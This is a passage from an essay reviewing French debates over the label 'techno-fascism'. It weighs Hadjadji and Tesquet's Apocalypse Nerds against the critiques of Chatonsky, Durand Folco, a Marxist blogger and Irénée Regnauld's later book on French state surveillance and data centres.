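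The Nazi people's community and the Network State both rank human beings without letting anyone vote on the ranking. Biological selection is also the most alarming item on Tesquet's list, and the one with the clearest link to Nazism. But the Nazis decided who belonged to the *Volk* by descent, and promised its members, at least in propaganda, that class would no longer divide them. A Network State, which by Hadjadji's account selects by capital, lets applicants buy their way in and leave again. This makes it more like an expensive club than a people's community, even if its views on heredity are unpleasant.

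Tesquet also said that the nationalists' idea of community refers "explicitly" to the Nazi one. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that nobody in the administration professes Nazism, and he would have done better to say that the two ideas are alike.

### Other names, and vectofascism

French writers also use several other words. Miranda writes of "neoreaction", the name the movement's theorists gave themselves. The economist Cédric Durand, in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, sees the alliance between Trump and the heads of the big platforms as a new stage in the rise of "techno-feudal" lords. The political scientist Asma Mhalla subtitled her 2025 book *Cyberpunk* "the new totalitarian system". In its notice for her November talk, *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, Citéphilo acknowledges that much today is not comparable to the 1920s and 1930s, and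 asks whether the time of techno-fascism has come or whether we have already reached the next stage.

Regnauld uses Hadjadji and Tesquet's word and gives it a French precedent. In the 1970s, French opponents of nuclear power denounced "electro-fascism" and "nucleocrats". In 1976 some of them camped at Mépieu, near the site of the future Superphénix reactor, and demanded a real democratic debate about it. Several hundred riot police moved in, and four people went to hospital. The precedent may not help Hadjadji and Tesquet much, because France built its reactors and remained a democracy, and anyone who already thinks activists use "fascism" too freely will see "electro-fascism" as a good example.

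The artist Grégory Chatonsky would keep "fascism" and replace "techno". In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism*, he grants that "technofascism" correctly describes some surface phenomena, such as billionaires' support for an authoritarian president and Musk's dismissal of civil servants, which Yarvin had recommended. But he thinks the term explains nothing. In his view, people who use it imagine that fascism existed first and then adopted technology as a tool. This makes the prefix only an ornament and lets them go on believing that bad men have hijacked a neutral technology.

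Chatonsky takes his alternative from machine learning. An AI system represents a word, an image or a user as a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a many-dimensional space where similar things lie close together. Chatonsky argues that politics has moved into this space. Twentieth-century fascists needed masses of people who marched together and saw the same giant portraits of the leader. Today an algorithm can synchronise the impulses of people who have never met, while showing each of them a different feed. When they do gather, as at the Capitol in January 2021, the network has already coordinated them.

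Chatonsky adds that algorithms now produce, on an industrial scale, what the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard called the *différend*, a dispute in which the two sides share no terms for settling it. His example is the advice of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to "flood the zone with shit". He thinks this differs from older propaganda because it overwhelms people with contradictory information that they no longer have the attention to sort.

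This answers the objection about the mass party better than anything Hadjadji and Tesquet said in their interview, since a movement that forms through personalised feeds may not need members or uniforms. Chatonsky is less convincing when he claims that neoreaction itself emerges from the properties of vector spaces. Yarvin began in 2007 with long blog posts that people had to seek out. Chatonsky also reads Thiel's remark that freedom and democracy are incompatible as a mathematical relation between variables, although libertarians had complained for generations that voters tax the rich.

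He also accuses people who use the term "technofascism" of two errors. One is treating technology as a neutral instrument. The other is following the philosopher Martin Heidegger in attributing a harmful essence to technology, so that everything from a nuclear power station to TikTok becomes techno-fascist and the critic can only long for the past. These views conflict, so while some people may hold the first and others the second, a single concept can hardly contain both.

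Chatonsky criticizes the term as journalists and activists use it. He doesn't name *Apocalypse Nerds*, Hadjadji or Tesquet, but part of his criticism still applies to them. Their definition, an authoritarian libertarianism that meets a use of power that is becoming fascist, doesn't mention technology and would apply equally to libertarians who had made their money in oil. They address technology better elsewhere. They told La Grande Conversation that techno-fascism is the way modern technology and its tools recompose historical fascism, and Tesquet's account of Palantir describes software that changes who makes decisions. The two vocabularies can also be used together, as Ajari and Chatonsky do in Luma's *Discussion avec Norman Ajari et Grégory Chatonsky*, a filmed conversation from the arts centre in Arles.

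### A defence from Canada

The Canadian Jonathan Durand Folco, who teaches at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, accepts the label with fewer reservations. His article in the Quebec review *Possibles* condenses two chapters of his book *Fascisme tranquille* and cites *Apocalypse Nerds* and Mhalla's *Cyberpunk* as works that have deepened the concept. He calls techno-fascism a new kind of neofascism, neither a simple repeat of Hitler or Mussolini nor a minor variant of today's far right. He says his study is interpretive and based on documents and concepts, without fieldwork. *Le technofascisme est parmi nous* (Durand Folco, 2026), which he wrote the same season for another Quebec review, discusses how to confront techno-fascism.

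Durand Folco's main contribution is to compare events with the "butterfly revolution", a plan Yarvin described in 2022 in which an elected leader takes absolute power. Durand Folco lists its seven steps: campaign on autocracy, purge the bureaucracy, ignore the courts, co-opt Congress, centralise the police, close the established media and the universities, and bring supporters into the streets. He matches the purge with DOGE, the attack on universities with the cuts at Columbia and Harvard, and the last step with 170 billion dollars for immigration police, detention centres and deportations.

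Some of these matches are loose. Columbia and Harvard lost money but are still open. On the courts, Durand Folco cites the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that a president has absolute immunity for acts within his constitutional powers, but judges gave Trump that protection, so he did not have to defy them. Salaried federal agents are also not the supporters in the streets whom Yarvin had in mind. Even a perfect match would show only that Trump was attempting what Durand Folco calls a "self-coup", in which an elected leader overrides the constitution to stay in power. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, and few historians call him a fascist.

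Durand Folco goes furthest when he writes about ICE. After an agent killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, he compared the agency's masked and heavily armed men to Mussolini's blackshirts and the Gestapo. The blackshirts were a party militia that beat up opponents before Mussolini held any office, whereas ICE is a federal agency that has served presidents of both parties. This difference matters for a feature-by-feature comparison with the 1920s, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a president who already commands an armed force the size of ICE has little need to build a militia.

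## Does the book give a few billionaires too much weight?

In October 2025, the blog Points d'ancrage criticized books like *Apocalypse Nerds* for personification, because they explain a change in capitalism by the intentions of a few billionaires. The blogger thinks they risk repeating the "fetishism" they are meant to fight. Marx used that word for treating a relation between people as if it were a property of a thing, and here the books would be treating such a relation as a property of Elon Musk.

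The blogger's own explanation is "tokenisation", the process by which digital capitalism turns objects, relationships, thoughts and feelings into separate units that a computer can process and a market can exchange. Language models cut text into tokens, vision systems convert images into vectors, and recommendation algorithms store desires as matrices. The blogger argues that the pursuit of profit must take this form once it reaches human thought, and that no group of billionaires chose it. Musk and Thiel are merely its "avatars". On this account, even the conflict with democracy has little to do with Thiel's convictions, because a system that treats every debate as data to optimise has no place for people who judge for themselves.

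If that is right, blaming Musk and Thiel excuses many other people. Wall Street bankers who deplore Musk's antics profit from algorithmic trading. Industrialists who find Thiel's transhumanism alarming digitise their production lines, insurers profile their customers with AI, and governments deploy biometric surveillance, and none of them needs Thiel's fantasies to do so. Some of these respectable people can offer themselves as the remedy, with "responsible" tech, "inclusive" capitalism or "aligned" AI (AI that reliably does what people want). The blogger regards these as more polite versions of the same process, and expects Musk to have many successors if he goes.

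Points d'ancrage concedes that the books' descriptions of the billionaires' plans for immortality and secession have some educational value, because even wild talk shows where the system is heading. The blogger also does not absolve Musk and Thiel, who embraced the system eagerly and want to speed up its most destructive tendencies.

The point about successors is convincing. ICE was a Palantir customer under Obama, and would probably find another supplier if Thiel retired. But "tokenisation" covers too much. A token in a language model is a fragment of text, which has little in common with a share order or a reading from a factory machine except that computers handle all of them. The theory also can't explain why things go wrong in one place and not another. Denmark has digitised its public administration about as thoroughly as any country, and it is still a democracy. Something other than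 computation must account for the difference between Copenhagen and Minneapolis. One possible explanation is the political influence of rich men like Thiel, who funded a future vice president's Senate campaign.

The complaint about false remedies hardly applies to *Apocalypse Nerds*, since Hadjadji and Tesquet never recommend responsible tech companies as the cure. A company can use the phrase "aligned" AI as advertising, but collective ownership would not solve the technical problem of alignment, because an AI system that belonged to everyone could also fail to do what people wanted.

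Other writers make the structural argument more carefully. Homo Mimeticus' *Le cas Peter Thiel* (2026) takes up a question from Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff's *Muskism* (2026). Slobodian and Tarnoff ask what Musk is a symptom of, rather than who he is, and answer that he is a symptom of the historical conditions that produce "techno-sovereignty", or political domination through technology. Slobodian is the historian whose influence the Montreuil booksellers had noticed in *Apocalypse Nerds*, so Hadjadji and Tesquet can hardly dismiss this approach as foreign to them.

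### Ideas and investments

Hadjadji would accept much of this criticism. In the January 2026 interview, she offered what she called a more Marxist reading, in which the emphasis on ideology helps mask a rather prosaic, materialist enterprise. She said Thiel's biblical references distract from a strategy of financial conquest. He wants to advance the companies he has invested in, especially Palantir, while Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want their share of the American defence budget.

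She added that defence is now the main source of growth for these four companies. That can't be right for Meta, which earns almost all its revenue from advertising, though it is much closer to the truth for Palantir, which gets a large share of its revenue from governments.

Thiel's theology is also an odd veil, because it attracts reporters. A businessman who cared only about contracts would do well to follow the example of Amazon, which won a contract to provide cloud computing for the CIA in 2013 without any doctrine of the end times. Verdier raised a different difficulty, telling Hadjadji that this ideology works in the sense that it mobilizes large numbers of people.

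Tesquet gave more weight to what the men believe. He said that when they talk about the collapse of civilisation, they are expressing anxiety more than analysis, and that the end of the world they announce is often hard to tell apart from their own. He saw them as both jubilant, because politics is going their way, and frightened of a present they find ungovernable.

Tesquet's best example shows that people can act from both belief and self-interest. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, presents investment as a way to help bring about the kingdom of God on earth. Tesquet compared her to the Baptist oilmen of Texas, who, according to the historian Fred Turner, felt they were carrying out God's will while they got rich. The oilmen may have been sincere, but they still pursued profit.

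Towards the end of the interview Tesquet came closer to Hadjadji's position. He warned that people pay more attention to Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist than to his recent investments, such as those in uranium enrichment, which could supply reactors for the AI industry. Verdier reminded him that he had once suggested reading these men's portfolios as political manifestos. Tesquet agreed enthusiastically, and said he would include Thiel's political investments, such as Vance, as well as the financial ones. This is good advice for a journalist, who can check the date and amount of an investment.

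This answers about half of the blogger's critique. Hadjadji and Tesquet examine the money as well as the speeches, but it is still mostly Thiel's money. His investments may show what he wants for the world, but they don't explain why a pension fund that doesn't share his interest in the Antichrist would buy the same shares, and the blogger cares more about the pension fund. Their account of how police forces come to depend on Palantir's software is a better reply, because that dependence would be just as strong if the company belonged to someone with unremarkable views.

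### Believers and opportunists

Missika also thought Hadjadji and Tesquet gave the ideologues too much weight, though for almost the opposite reason. He said that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other chief executives rallied to Trump out of pragmatism. He said all of them would adapt if the midterm elections were fair and the Democrats won.

Tesquet replied that some of Trump's own allies suspect the same thing. Steve Bannon and a number of national-conservatives distrust the tech elite because they think people who have changed sides once could easily do it again. But they regard Thiel as a central ideologue of the movement, who can give it intellectual direction and keep it going between elections. They also count on the investors with South African backgrounds, including David Sacks, who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They are much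 warier of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, whose public shows of loyalty they consider token gestures.

So Tesquet is largely reporting the nationalists' own distinction between committed and opportunistic allies. Bannon has his own reasons to belittle his rivals for influence over the president, and he has no special knowledge of Zuckerberg's convictions. Still, the distinction is plausible, and by drawing it Tesquet concedes most of Missika's point. If Zuckerberg is an opportunist, the guests at Trump's inauguration in January 2025 were a few believers and a larger number of executives who wanted to stay on good terms with the government, rather than a techno-fascist elite.

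But Missika's test is weak. Whatever the result of the midterms, the president stays in office and keeps his influence over contracts, tariffs and regulators, so a pragmatic executive would have good reason to keep flattering him. A Democratic president would be a much better test. Even then, executives who changed sides might keep the contracts they had signed under Trump, and the new government might welcome their software.

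Missika's and the blogger's explanations lead to incompatible conclusions about what an election would do. A change of government would solve much of the problem if it comes from a handful of ideologues and a crowd of opportunists, but very little of it if it comes from digital capitalism itself. Hadjadji and Tesquet are somewhere in between, since their argument depends on Thiel being more than a symptom and on Palantir's hold on the state outlasting Trump.

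The ideologues' importance also depends on how far their ideas have spread, which nobody has measured. Boussac makes this point in her June 2026 review of *Les Lumières sombres*, Arnaud Miranda's book on neoreaction. *Apocalypse Nerds* has the same difficulty because Hadjadji and Tesquet rely on many of the same writers.

Miranda considers neoreaction the ideological matrix of Trump's second term and calls it a real success. Boussac thinks Miranda's own evidence shows a rather mixed one. Neoreactionary writers often contradict one another, and nothing suggests that anyone except Trump could hold the currents of the far right together. Javier Milei is not a neoreactionary, although some people close to him spread the ideas. In France, a few small outlets publish translations, such as the blog of the collective RAGE Culture and the publishing house of the identitarian activist Julien Rochedy.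 Miranda finds that the French parties have not really taken up the ideas, and he doubts that they will in a country with so little taste for libertarianism.

The evidence in *Apocalypse Nerds* is mainly about who read, funded or met whom. It can establish that Vance knows Yarvin's work, but not whether Vance would have acted differently without it.

One could answer that neoreaction doesn't need many readers. American conservatives had to persuade suburban voters, whereas Yarvin wants a small group to take over the state from above, and a few well-placed readers might be enough for that. But this answer gives even more weight to the intentions of a few people, which is what the critics of personification object to.

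### Two pages of remedies

Verdier's one regret was that the book's call to action takes up only the last two pages. He liked those pages, which cover local solidarity and empathy and mention the philosopher Cynthia Fleury, but he wondered whether they were enough to meet a geopolitical challenge that also involves power. Missika joked that the remedies would be the next book.

Hadjadji admitted that she and Tesquet could have been clearer. Since the techno-fascists talk so much about metaphysics, she said, their opponents should start their resistance from what these people will actually leave behind: ever larger data centres, limitless extraction of resources, and infrastructure in private hands. She also wanted the left to give up the hope, which some Marxists kept alive, that technology would bring emancipation. She considers that hope entirely out of date under present conditions.

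Verdier disagreed. He would rather concentrate on AI's owners than make a political analysis of AI itself, because "the technology isn't the problem." When Hadjadji pointed out that a handful of companies produce most AI, he said that this was just what he meant, and that there could have been open-source models, public research and public infrastructure instead.

Hadjadji wanted much more open opposition to the giant AI investments, which in her view feed a closed economy while politicians lend them legitimacy. When a data centre opens in the United States, she said, electricity prices rise and ordinary households pay. She did not want to stop researchers at the CNRS, France's national research centre, or people trying to build local AI.

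Hadjadji and Verdier are closer than they sound, since both object to the companies and both would keep public research. But Verdier's answer doesn't address electricity use. A data centre uses as much power under public ownership as under Musk's, and the neighbours' bills depend on how regulators divide the cost of the grid. Hadjadji never said how much computing she would allow a public laboratory, and a ban on large data centres would limit the public models Verdier favours as well as private ones.

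Hadjadji's proposal has one clear advantage over the rest of the book's argument because it doesn't focus on individuals at all. People can oppose a data centre because of its water and electricity use without knowing whether the owner reads Carl Schmitt. It is a pity that the book devotes so little space to this subject.

Verdier then criticised the left, saying it had not talked about technology for twenty years, and asked, laughing, whether it needed an accelerationism of its own. Hadjadji had read some left-wing accelerationists and was very sceptical, but she thought they were right that techno-capitalists had captured the left's old ability to imagine utopias. Missika thought the left had lost that ability because its great utopia was the welfare state, which it could only defend once it had built it.

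### Regnauld and the French version

Irénée Regnauld's *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons") came out with the left-wing publisher La Fabrique on 11 September 2026, a year after *Apocalypse Nerds*. Regnauld is a sociologist working on a doctorate and a co-founder of Le Mouton numérique, an association that criticises digital technology. He devotes about a third of the book's 208 pages to what should be done.

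His introduction cites *Apocalypse Nerds* once, in a footnote to the word "technofascism", which he says people now use for the authoritarian phase that Silicon Valley is imposing on the world. He neither praises the book nor argues with it, but some of what he says next could serve as a criticism. He accepts the need to name what is happening in the United States, but warns that this focus has the perverse effect of suggesting that the problem comes from elsewhere. French readers may then blame one foreign country as well as a few individuals, and while worrying about Thiel they may overlook their own interior ministry.

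The book opens with Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, where he told Europeans, in effect, to drop their regulations. Regnauld finds this scene too convenient. The day before, Emmanuel Macron had announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for data centres in France. Regnauld thinks the two sides agree on the main goal, which is to digitise everything, whatever the consequences. He notes that Gabriel Attal, as prime minister in 2024, used the word "simplification" 24 times in a speech about bringing AI into the administration. He also cites a March 2026 investigation by the news site Disclose, which reported that French police were illegally using facial recognition on their phones.

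Regnauld combines parts of Verdier's and Hadjadji's proposals. He wants democratic control over the design of technology, which would mean reducing some uses and assigning the rest to purposes that people have openly debated. He would place the infrastructure under social ownership and create a right not to digitise, or to undo digitisation. He welcomes campaigns against data centres but considers them insufficient unless they also attack the choices that make the centres necessary. A group that monitors these conflicts had counted about fifteen in France by December 2025. Regnauld also notes that the French are among the world's heaviest users of generative AI, which makes it hard to win support for total refusal.

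The first reviews were friendly. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, praises Regnauld for rejecting the simplifications of both the right and the left. He reads the book as describing an "ordinary fascisation of the state" in France more than a techno-fascism. This fascisation grew out of an administration fond of files, wider police powers, harsher immigration law and the pursuit of benefit claimants. The idea is close to Hadjadji's view of fascism as a process, but here ministers and officials drive the process more than investors do. Guillaud takes "techno-fascism" to mean that digital technology has authoritarian effects built into it. Hadjadji and Tesquet define it as a political alliance, so his contrast weakens their argument less than it appears to.

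Regnauld blames decades of state policy, but still returns to the billionaires and their friends. Guillaud reports that Regnauld profiles the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau and the entrepreneur Carlos Diaz, whom Guillaud calls a clique of deranged "freaks". The book also features the investor Pierre Entremont, who promised to prioritize funding entrepreneurs with an IQ above 130 and put money into Orasio, a company that aims to become the Palantir of video surveillance. In its summary, the publisher urges readers to identify the people at the controls. Focusing on individuals is evidently hard to avoid, perhaps because readers remember details such as an IQ threshold more easily than a description of administrative culture.

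In *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, an interview for the left-wing weekly Politis, Lefèvre (2026) asked Regnauld to define techno-fascism. He began with French public systems that sort and monitor people, whereas Hadjadji and Tesquet focus on the meeting of libertarians and Trump. The headline, that technology is not intrinsically fascist, is his answer to critics who condemn technology as such. In a comment under the same week's Hors Série programme, one viewer took the opposite view, writing that nuclear technology, at least, is intrinsically fascist because it requires secrecy and puts power in the hands of a few engineers.

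Manuel Cervera-Marzal, who presented that programme, joked that it would be reassuring to think of techno-fascism as an American speciality, like guns on open sale and litre bottles of soda. He described a convergence of the far right and the "extreme centre", which put the state at the service of capital and technology at the service of order. In *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, a podcast episode from the technology news site Next, Saliou (2026) wanted to help listeners make sense of the campaign for the 2027 presidential election. Neither Cervera-Marzal's introduction nor Saliou's names Hadjadji or Tesquet, who had done most to define "techno-fascism" in France.

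The sharper disagreement concerned the middle part of Regnauld's book, where he criticises other French critics of technology. He objects to those who want to break with industrial modernity, and to those who call for a halt to AI without questioning the capitalist order behind it. Two historians, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), replied with *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* in the ecological review Terrestres. They went back to the foundations of technology criticism and stressed the materiality of technologies, which Regnauld also addresses. His introduction discusses mining, water and waste, and cites a forecast that European data centres will use 165 to 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 97 in 2023.

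In the January interview, Tesquet described French politicians who were importing American methods. *Technofascisme, made in France* (2026), the second programme in the series Tech Paf from the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, has a title that presents techno-fascism as a domestic product. This is the better description of police files and the surveillance of benefit claimants, which French governments built up over decades without Thiel's help. "Import" still seems about right for an investor who ranks founders by IQ.
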